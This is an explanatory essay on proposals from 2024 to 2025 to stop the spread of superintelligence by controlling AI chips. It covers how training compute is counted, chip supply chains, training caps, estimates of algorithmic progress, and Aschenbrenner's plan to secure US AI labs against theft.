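# Compute-based nonproliferation in 2024–2025 proposals on superintelligence: chip security, chip tracking and training caps

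## What it means to control AI through computing power

Compute-based nonproliferation is the attempt to prevent some or all people from obtaining dangerous AI by controlling the specialised chips that developers need to build it. "Compute" means computing power, and "nonproliferation" comes from nuclear policy, where governments have long tried to stop the spread of weapons by controlling uranium and plutonium. Between June 2024 and November 2025, a number of researchers, campaigners and technology executives applied the idea to superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some would deny it to terrorists or rival governments, others to everyone. All of them rely on a link between the amount of computation that goes into a model and what the model can do. The computation needed for a given capability falls from year to year, so it matters a great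 deal how long a control is meant to last.

### How developers train a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. Training software sets the weights by showing the network examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights to reduce those errors. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times. The finished model consists of its weights, so anyone with a copy of them can run and modify it. If the developer lets anyone download the weights, the model is called open-weight.

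The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training refines the result with narrower data, human ratings or problems whose answers a program can check. It takes less computation, though a growing share of recent improvement has come from it. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Later developers can sometimes spend far less through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, but this requires that someone has already built the stronger model.

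Developers spend this much because the spending has produced better models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's errors fall predictably as its size, data and training compute grow. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 350 million times over 13 years, doubling about every six months. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only about every two years, so developers made up the difference by spending more and training for longer. According to an analysis cited in IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, about 40% of the growth came from using more chips, 33% from longer runs and 27% from better chips.

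### Counting the computation

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware performs such operations. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, likens a FLOP count to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s its speed. A model's training compute is the total number of operations that went into training it, and Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, give the standard way to estimate it from the hardware:

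**training compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × time**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. It is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish.

In 90 days at 50% utilisation, 10,000 H100s, the NVIDIA chips commonly used as the field's unit of comparison, would perform about 3.85 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). NVIDIA lists the H100's speed at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, but this assumes the chip can skip half the calculations. Without that shortcut, the speed is about 990 trillion operations per second, or 990 TFLOP/s. At 50% utilisation, 10,000 chips therefore perform 4.95 × 10^18 operations per second, and 90 days contain 7,776,000 seconds. A single H100 would need nearly 2,500 years to do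 the same work, so large runs need thousands of chips with fast links between them.

The example is close to a real case, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024 that was trained on 16,384 H100s using about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues reach that figure by a second method, multiplying the number of weights in use by the number of training tokens (word fragments) and then by six. The six counts two operations per weight for each token the model reads and four more to work out the corrections. A fuller calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more. The hardware formula has the advantage that an inspector can use it without knowing the model's design or data.

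By late 2026 this was a modest run. The largest run in the public summary from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's use of computation, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The 10,000 chips in the example would need more than three years to match it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used computing capacity equal to some 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had devoted all of that capacity to one run at 50% utilisation, it could have matched Grok 4 in a week.

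A rule written in FLOP must also specify which operations count. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the same chips running for the same 90 days can produce quite different totals. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A developer near a legal limit would have an incentive to move work into any category the law leaves out.

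### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Apart from skilled people, an AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are hard to restrict because anyone who obtains a copy can make another, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, so two parties can't use the same capacity at once, and a chip's holder can shut others out by unplugging it. Inspectors can also count chips and look up their speed. Large clusters are hard to hide because they show up in power contracts, building permits and satellite images. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. They acknowledge that a determined state might hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding a data centre tells an inspector little about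 what its owner runs there.

AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and few firms can make them. A government with influence over a handful of these companies therefore has influence over nearly the whole supply. The American company NVIDIA designs most of the chips, though Google, Amazon and AMD now design large numbers of their own. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all AI chips and, by Epoch AI's estimate, holds about 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication. To print the finest circuits, TSMC depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands builds and which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which stores data and feeds it to the processor fast enough that it doesn't sit idle. Only SK Hynix and Samsung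 of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply this memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three as effectively sold out, with the shortage likely to last through 2027.

China is the main exception to this concentration. It has been building its own supply chain, and US export controls give it a strong reason to do so. Epoch AI projects that NVIDIA's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory will be 73 times that of Huawei, the Chinese chip designer, in 2026 and 11 times in 2028, while NVIDIA gets increasingly more computation out of each gigabyte. Together, these figures imply that Huawei will have about a hundredth of NVIDIA's output in 2028. Concentration therefore looks like a sound assumption for the next few years, but a weaker one for a regime that has to last for decades, since the number of suppliers could grow.

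Controlling computing power doesn't help much once a model exists. Running one copy takes far less hardware than training the model did, perhaps a few dozen chips according to a 2024 estimate by Sastry and colleagues, and anyone who steals or downloads the weights can run the model without training it. Proposals to control chips therefore usually include measures to guard the weights.

### Chip security, chip tracking and training caps

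The proposals use three kinds of provision, and it is worth keeping them apart because they fail in different ways.

*Chip security* keeps chips away from people who should not have them, or stops those people from using them. It includes export licences, action against smugglers, and on-chip controls, which are hardware or firmware features that report a chip's location, require a licence or limit the chip's use.

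With *chip tracking*, a government or an international body uses registries, sales records, inspections and reports from data centres to learn where the chips are and who holds them. Tracking prevents nothing by itself, but it can reveal a missing batch of chips or an undeclared building full of them.

*Training caps* limit what even a lawful owner may do. A compute cap sets a maximum for the training compute of one model, or for the speed at which a system may run. It differs from thresholds already in law, such as the one in the EU's AI Act. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission and assess the model's risks, among other duties, but may still train it. The 90-day run worked out above would use almost four times that much compute, which would be legal under the Act but would violate a cap set at the same number.

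A training cap requires chip tracking, because otherwise nobody would know who had exceeded it. Tracking and chip security can work without a cap, and whether a proposal includes one depends mostly on whom the proposal is meant to stop.

One aim is to deny dangerous capabilities to rogue actors, such as terrorist groups, while responsible states and companies carry on. The enforcers own most of the chips and give up little. Denying these capabilities to a rival state is also selective, but much harder, since a large state can build chip factories and hide data centres. The other aim is to deny superintelligence to everyone, including the enforcers. This requires training caps, and the governments and firms with the most chips must accept limits on themselves and believe that the others are complying. Universal denial is easier to police in one respect, at least at first, because the few organisations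 able to train frontier models run very large, conspicuous sites, whereas a terrorist group needs only one sufficiently dangerous model, which may be several years old.

### The comparison with enriched uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium, a comparison made in much of the literature. Sastry and colleagues compare the two processes step by step. Miners dig up ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into fuel or, with further enrichment, into material for weapons. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to turn data into models, some harmless and some harmful. Both processes are slow and expensive and pass through a few places that inspectors can monitor. Chips have an advantage for control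 because some steps in their production have only one manufacturer, while each type of equipment on the nuclear export-control lists has between 6 and 59. A chip is more like the centrifuge that enriches uranium than the uranium itself, since it does the processing and is not used up.

The parallel between chips and uranium is weaker in other respects. Uranium's radioactivity helps customs officers find it, but chips aren't radioactive. A bomb design is of little use without the material, whereas anyone who copies a model's weights has the finished product.

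The most serious difference for how long a control regime can last, however, is whether the required quantity stays stable. Physics sets the amount of fissile material a bomb needs, and clever design can lower it only so far, so a limit that made sense decades ago still makes sense. The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling as researchers find better methods and better data, a trend called algorithmic progress. If, purely for illustration, the requirement fell to a third each year, a capability that now takes 10,000 H100s running for 90 days would take about 3,300 for the same 90 days after one year, 370 after three and 41 after five. Newer chips would lower these numbers further. A cap written in FLOP is unaffected by faster chips because it counts operations regardless of speed, but a registry that covers only clusters above a certain number of chips is affected by both trends.

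In nuclear inspections, breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. For AI, it is the time between a party's decision to break the rules and its completion of a dangerous system. Dividing the compute required for training by the combined speed of the party's hidden chips gives a rough estimate. If the compute required falls to a third, a 90-day breakout time becomes 30 days, even if the party smuggles no more chips.

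Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two consequences of this decline. Under the "access effect", a fixed level of performance costs less over time, so more actors can reach it. This gradually weakens attempts to shut out rogue actors. Under the "performance effect", a fixed investment buys a better model each year. This is a problem for a universal cap, because developers who obey it can still train more capable models every year, perhaps eventually including the kind of system the cap was meant to prevent.

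Sastry and colleagues conclude that controls on compute may affect when and to whom a capability spreads more than whether it spreads. They propose that society use the delay to build defences, with help from the more powerful models that leading developers will have by then. This is a reasonable way to stay ahead of terrorists, but it helps much less with a plan to prevent superintelligence everywhere. Under such a plan, there is no more powerful model to use for defence, and the regime has to lower its caps, restrict research into better algorithms, or accept that its controls will work only for a limited time.

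### The five proposals

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urges the United States to secure its leading AI projects against theft, above all by China, as they approach AGI (AI that performs at about human level across cognitive tasks). *A Narrow Path* (October 2024) is a phased plan that starts with a twenty-year halt to the development of superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, combines deterrence between states that can sabotage each other's AI projects with denying chips to rogue actors. In *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for legal limits on computation near the level of that year's largest systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft international agreement (November 2025) goes furthest. It would set a much lower cap on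 training, monitor chips and restrict research.

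## How fast the computation needed for a given capability falls

Every limit on chips or training compute leaves a margin between the compute it allows and the compute a dangerous system would need. Algorithmic progress shrinks that margin by reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Published estimates of this reduction range from about 2× to 60× per year. A hundredfold margin would last more than six years at the low end of that range and little more than one year at the high end.

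### The standard estimate

When the five proposals appeared, the usual reference was *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper gathered results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predict the next word in standard collections of text. It used the results for the 231 models whose size, training data and date were known well enough.

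Their starting point was a scaling law that relates a model's error to its size and its data:

**error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β**

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that remains however large N and D become, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Ho and colleagues modified the formula so that each weight and each token counts for more every year. A model from 2020 therefore performs like a 2015 model with more weights and more training data. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so multiplying the yearly gains from size and data gives the yearly gain in "effective compute".

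They tried about 90 variants of the equation and tested each on models left out of the fit. In their preferred variant, the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a fall of about 2.7× a year, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×. Later writers round the estimate to 3×. The interval may be too narrow. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay giving its author's own views, gives the study's estimate as 3× with an interval of 1.5× to 64×, calculated on updated data.

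The estimate covers only pre-training, and it combines the effects of better methods and better data because the equation cannot separate them. The trend implies a 22,000-fold reduction in compute from 2014 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues observed no reduction that large in their dataset. They caution that their work gives no compelling evidence that a very small model, trained with every modern improvement, could match a much larger one. They also found that growth in compute had contributed more to performance than algorithms had.

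The transformer, the 2017 network design that nearly all language models now use, stood out among the improvements. One estimate is that older designs needed 7.2 times as much compute to reach the same error, though the interval runs from 3.3 to 45.7 times. That gain is estimated to equal nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

### Faster estimates from later models

Newer data suggest a faster decline. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, a co-author of MIRI's draft agreement, studied models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on a capability index, Scher selected the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through their compute over time. A weighted average of the slopes gives a fall of 60× a year, and the median gives 16×. Overall, Scher expected a fall of about 20×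 over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

Other estimates lie between Scher's and the older figure. Epoch AI's essay lists a 2025 follow-up by Ho and others, which found 6×, 10× or 20× a year depending on the method, and a study by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, which found 3×. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about 4×, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The Epoch AI essay's own guess is 10× for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, though it notes that this guess might change from one day to the next.

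Some of the disagreement is real, since Scher's models are newer than those in the 2024 study and his figure includes gains from post-training. Much of it comes from having too little data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and few benchmarks stay useful for long, so a trend may be fitted to only a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone gives a fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. The estimate also depends on the capability level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy in image recognition halved every 7.7 months, while that needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months.

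The fast estimates may also be too high. Developers can tune models to benchmarks in ways that don't improve their performance on other work. Statistical studies have also tended to assume, wrongly, that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that, once this is corrected, progress could be up to nine times slower than one of the estimates. A rate of "several times a year" seems well supported, but any single number is a guess.

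Scher's figure measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. This is the relevant rate for a government trying to stop terrorists from reproducing last year's best model. It is less clearly relevant to a cap meant to prevent superintelligence, because no superintelligence exists to imitate and the first one has to come from methods nobody has yet shown to work at that level.

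### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of the 22,000-fold saving. They replaced a small transformer's modern components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute each change required. Most components saved less than 2×. All the tested improvements together saved 7.9× compared with an LSTM, the main design before the transformer, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7×. Even allowing for untested improvements, the total at small scale was below 100×.

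They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8× at one level of performance to 29× at a better one. They extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the typical training compute of a notable model in 2023, and found that switching from LSTMs to transformers reduces the compute needed by 352×. Balancing model size and training data better contributes another 3.7×, and everything else contributes 2.6×. Multiplied together, these reduce the compute needed by roughly 3,360×, or 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the reduction comes from the first two changes, whose benefit depends on scale.

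If this is right, the yearly rate partly reflects growth in compute budgets. Budgets were growing by about 4× a year, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with them. Measured against an LSTM, algorithms would have seemed to improve every year even if nobody had invented anything after the transformer. A developer with a fixed budget would have gained once, by switching to the transformer, and much less afterwards.

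The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data quality, and they exclude post-training and everything after 2023. Epoch AI's essay points out that capabilities improved in the year before its publication although training compute did not grow much, which better data would explain more easily than scale. Developers have replaced raw web text with heavily filtered and artificially generated material, and they spend billions of dollars on it.

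Gundlach and colleagues suggest that algorithms may have improved by only 20× in a decade for training runs of 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give for hardware. This does little to help nonproliferation, because the proposals deal with training runs at least a million times larger, where the gains from algorithms are much greater.

### The price of computation

The cost of reaching a given capability falls faster than the compute requirement because hardware also gets cheaper. According to Sastry and colleagues, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, or grows 1.4× a year. If the compute requirement also falls 3× a year, the cost falls about 4.2× a year. A training run that costs $100 million today would cost $3.7 million in three years with better methods alone, and $1.3 million with cheaper hardware as well.

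Falling chip prices make no difference to a cap written in FLOP, but they help a group limited by its budget. Governments have some influence over these prices. Export controls can keep chips expensive for years, as can a memory shortage, but nobody can withdraw a training method after publication.

*The Price of Progress* (2025), another paper by Gundlach and colleagues, finds that the price of using frontier models to achieve a given benchmark score has fallen 5× to 10× a year. Some of the fall comes from competition between sellers and some from cheaper hardware. To remove both effects, the paper looks only at open models and divides out the decline in hardware prices, which leaves about 3× a year for algorithms. The match with the 2024 estimate gives that estimate less support than it seems to, because the 2024 figure concerns training models rather than running them.

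### Distillation and open weights

Once a stronger model exists, followers can reduce the compute they need by distilling it. Epoch AI's essay cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT while using about 3% of the original's training compute, a thirty- to fortyfold saving in one step. The usual accounting somewhat overstates the saving because it leaves out the compute used to train the large model. Distillation also does little to help followers overtake the leader.

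In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Reuters reported in November that, according to one US official, Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Export controls on chips don't address distillation, which requires access to a model's answers. Companies sell those answers over the internet, so a regime meant to prevent distillation has to control customers' access as well as hardware.

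Open-weight release also lets others build on the model. Epoch AI's essay cites estimates that a single improvement in post-training often helps a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would, so a downloaded model may later acquire abilities it lacked when its developer tested it.

### Who reaches a new capability first

The access and performance effects that Pilz, Heim and Brown describe operate at the same time, so a developer with more compute reaches each new capability before a developer with less compute that uses the same methods. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer with a ninth of the leader's compute reaches it two years after the leader.

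Sastry and colleagues' idea of using the delay to build defences depends on this lead. If Gundlach and colleagues' results hold, the lead would be larger, because improvements that work best at large scale most benefit whoever has the most chips. Secrecy would also increase the lead.

Faster progress, however, shortens the warning time between the leader reaching a capability and smaller developers reaching it. If the computation needed falls 10× a year, a developer with a ninth of the leader's compute is less than one year behind, and distillation or theft could reduce the delay to months. There may also be no warning, because a small developer with a better, secret method could reach the capability first, or the leader may fail to test for it.

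### Whether better algorithms need large experiments

The compute needed for a given capability falls towards a fixed cap over time, but the cap might also slow that fall if researchers need large training runs to find better methods and show that they work. This question first arose in a separate debate about whether AI systems that do AI research could improve themselves rapidly without more chips.

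Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and small experiments in which a University of Chicago team found that the largest past advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains why with a hypothetical method that saves 2× compute at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000× at 10^25. A researcher who could test it only at the smaller scale would see a modest improvement and might well drop it. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says the opposite mistake is also common, since many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

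Developers might continue to find gains below any cap if much of the recent gain comes from better training data, which may depend less on scale. There may also be many undiscovered improvements that work equally well at every scale, or some that work so well at large scale that small tests reveal them. Epoch AI's essay says these are probably hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already, but it does not rule them out. Past results also come from a period when compute was growing quickly and researchers had little reason to look for methods that do without it.

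A cap would probably slow the decline but is unlikely to stop it. The size of the effect depends on the cap's level. A limit near 10^25 FLOP would leave room for most of the experiments behind today's methods, and a much lower one would leave less. Scale-dependence could also make progress under a cap less even. By Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, someone confined to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP who moved from an LSTM to a transformer would immediately gain 352× in compute efficiency, equal to more than five years of decline at 3× a year. A regime could therefore see years of slow progress and then lose most of its margin to one new design. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would restrict research as well as training.

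### When AI systems do the research

All of these estimates describe progress made mainly by people. In late 2026 there was evidence that AI had begun to raise the rate.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

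METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other factors probably more important in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and credited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. That explanation fits the earlier part of the acceleration better than the later.

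If an index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, a doubling of its pace could mean that the compute needed for a given capability is falling much more than twice as fast. Suppose physical compute grows 4× a year and methods and data contribute 3×, so effective compute grows 12×. For the index to rise twice as fast, effective compute has to grow 144× a year (12 × 12). If physical compute still grows only 4×, methods and data have to contribute 36×. If the index rises only 1.4 times as fast, which is METR's lower figure, they have to contribute about 8×. The 36× and 8× figures are illustrations, and they concern well-specified tasks at one company, whose methods outsiders may not learn for some time.

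METR saw better estimates, based on algorithmic progress at Anthropic, but the company redacted them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could accelerate other developers. An authority setting a compute cap would need this kind of evidence.

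*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of the research process, the choice of experiments. On eight open-ended AI research problems, the model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI system, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time on one H100. The baseline for each problem was the best attempt by any of 24 human experts working under the same conditions. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing time the model and the expert needed to reach the same score.

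Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 2.3 times the experts' efficiency (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Leading models' efficiency at reaching a good answer had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results kept doubling about every 14.6 months. The problems also had quick feedback and easily checked solutions, which much real research lacks.

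These results bear on the dispute over whether experimental compute limits progress. If it does, AI researchers that need half as much of it would be slowed less by a cap than human researchers would. The experiments also used far less compute than any cap would allow. An H100 running at full 16-bit speed for 40 hours performs about 1.4 × 10^20 operations, around a seventieth of the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring would begin under MIRI's draft. It remains open whether methods found at that scale would still work in a large training run.

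### How long a margin lasts

The rate of decline can now be turned into a duration. Let C be the compute that a regime permits, and suppose that a dangerous capability today needs M times as much. If the requirement falls by a factor r each year, then after t years it is

**M × C / r^t**

The margin ends when this equals C, which happens when r^t = M. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

**t = ln M / ln r**

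| Rate of decline (r) | Margin of 10× | Margin of 100× | Margin of 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10.0 years |
| 3× a year | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10× a year | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 20× a year | 0.8 years | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |
| 60× a year | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

Because the rule is logarithmic, making the cap ten times lower adds the same amount of time whatever the margin was before. It adds only 2.1 years if the computation needed falls 3× a year, and one year if it falls 10×. Slowing research can add more time. If restrictions reduced the decline from 3× a year to 1.7×, roughly the square root of 3, every margin would last twice as long.

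The rule needs adjusting for limits that are not written in FLOP. If a rogue group is limited by its budget, falling hardware prices add to the decline, so r should be the yearly factor for better methods multiplied by the yearly factor for cheaper hardware. If these are 3× and 1.4×, a hundredfold margin lasts 3.2 years instead of 4.2. Distillation reduces M. At a rate of 3× a year, a one-off saving of 30× shortens the time the margin lasts by 3.1 years, provided that a model with the capability already exists.

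The margin M is even harder to estimate than r, at least for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and they propose a low cap for that reason. If the true margin is a tenth of what the negotiators assumed, and the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, the cap fails 2.1 years earlier than they expected. If they had assumed a margin of 10×, there was no margin from the start.

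## Situational Awareness and the call to secure AGI projects (2024–2025)

The durations calculated above assume that better training methods soon reach everyone who could use them. Leopold Aschenbrenner wants to prevent that. In *Situational Awareness*, he proposes no compute cap and urges the United States to build the largest training clusters it can. He would restrict the flow of model weights and research findings out of American laboratories. A rival without the newest methods needs more computation to reach the same capability, so his plan uses secrecy to protect the margin that other plans would protect with a cap.

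OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He said it was because he had sent a safety document to outside experts for comment, which the company treated as a leak, The New Atlantis reported in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He then launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the 165-page series of essays, so he stood to profit if his forecast came true.

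### Why he expected AGI by 2027

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first main chapter, Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude. Frontier models' compute had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly 3.2×, and better algorithms had added about as much. Together they raised effective compute by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He likens GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a bright high-school student. He expects another three to six orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of five, a 100,000-fold increase.

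He also counts gains from "unhobbling", his term for inexpensive changes that let a model use abilities it already has. Developers can let it reason step by step, give it tools, or train it to work on one problem for the equivalent of weeks. He argues that if the first jump took models from the level of a preschooler to that of a high-school student, a second jump of the same size could produce systems able to do the work of an AI researcher.

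The comparison with schoolchildren is the weak step in Aschenbrenner's argument. Scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next word, and nobody has used them to derive how much effective compute a model needs to replace a researcher. Aschenbrenner himself gives wide error bars, mainly because developers were running out of internet text to train on.

AGI matters so much in Aschenbrenner's plan because it could do AI research. He expected superintelligence by 2030 and thought millions of automated researchers might compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. METR measured a doubled pace at Anthropic, which points in this direction, but a decade of progress in a year would require a tenfold pace.

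### What a thief would gain

Aschenbrenner doubted that a shortage of chips would keep China behind. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he noted that Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, and estimated that a Huawei AI chip was only two to three times worse than NVIDIA's equivalent in performance per dollar. He thought electricity would limit the largest clusters more than chip supply would, and China had built about as much generating capacity in the previous decade as the United States has in total. He left open how many AI chips China could make. Epoch AI's later projections of how far Huawei will trail NVIDIA suggest that he underestimated the chip constraint.

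If China can match American hardware, the American lead has to come from software, which can be copied. *Lock Down the Labs* discusses two things a spy might steal, the first of which is model weights. Aschenbrenner's worst case is the theft of a model that can do AI research, just before its owners set it to work on improving AI. The thief could then do the same, and the American lead would vanish, however large it had been. The thief would still need a great many chips to run millions of copies of the model, so export controls would remain somewhat useful after a theft.

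The second is what he calls algorithmic secrets, the training recipes that get better results from a given amount of compute. He estimates that by the time AGI arrives, these could be worth as much to the United States as having 10 to 100 times more compute, whereas export controls raise the cost of compute in China perhaps threefold. He bases the estimate on a trend in which algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year, so that two years of discoveries give a tenfold advantage and four years give a hundredfold advantage.

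Secrets also need protection earlier than weights do. An AGI's weights don't exist until someone trains it, but Aschenbrenner believed that researchers were already inventing the necessary methods in 2024 and would leak them to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Some critics reply that the methods are of little use without the practical know-how of the people who invented them. Aschenbrenner answers that Chinese companies already know how to run large training jobs, and that a researcher could explain most of the methods in an hour-long call.

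Aschenbrenner's historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and, under pressure from his colleague Leo Szilard, withheld the result. In Germany, Walther Bothe made the same measurement, got it wrong, and had no published figure to check it against. The German project turned to heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner considers a decisive mistake. However, withholding the result worked only because Bothe made an error, since a correct measurement would have given Germany the answer without spying.

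### The security he asks for

Some of the security measures Aschenbrenner proposes are ordinary, and AI laboratories could adopt them immediately by copying quantitative trading firms. Employees at these firms could reveal their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation but mostly don't. However, he thinks no private company can keep out Chinese spies on its own once the Chinese government makes AGI a priority for them.

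At that stage the laboratories' researchers would work in rooms built for handling classified information. They would need security clearances, accept constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave for another employer. Each would know only part of the work, and several people would have to approve any code before it ran. Data centres would be cut off from outside networks, and guarded and fortified like the most secure military bases. *Situational Awareness* calls for this protection at sites that run finished models as well as those that train them, since both hold the weights. It also calls for encryption built into the hardware, checks on every supplier, regular test attacks by the National Security Agency, and clusters on American soil rather than in dictatorships that offer cheap funding.

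All this would slow research. Aschenbrenner replies that a laboratory that accepts a 10% slowdown alone may lose to its competitors. If all of a country's laboratories accept it, however, the country keeps 90% of its progress as a lead over foreign rivals, while a country that leaks everything keeps no lead. This argument for compulsion leads him to a government project. In *The Project* he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading laboratories will more or less voluntarily merge into a national effort, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site. He expects an arrangement like the Pentagon's contracts with Boeing rather than outright nationalisation. Companies would sell civilian applications later.

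*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a forum essay, disputes the prediction. It argues that governments already keep military uses of general technologies secret without controlling the whole industry behind them, and that AI may be an input to thousands of products rather than one weapon. The objection is reasonable for ordinary AI, but it is weaker if the thing to protect is a model that can design its own successors, because any company holding one could start the process Aschenbrenner fears.

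### A two-year lead and what follows it

The plan would deny superintelligence above all to the Chinese government, but also to Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups. The United States and its democratic allies would build it, and private American companies would lose sole control of it.

Aschenbrenner wants a lead of about two years. He argues that with a lead of one or two months, the United States would have to rush from AGI to superintelligence without stopping to check whether the new systems were safe. A two-year lead would let it spend, say, six months making them controllable and still finish first. It could use more of the time to build defences against new weapons.

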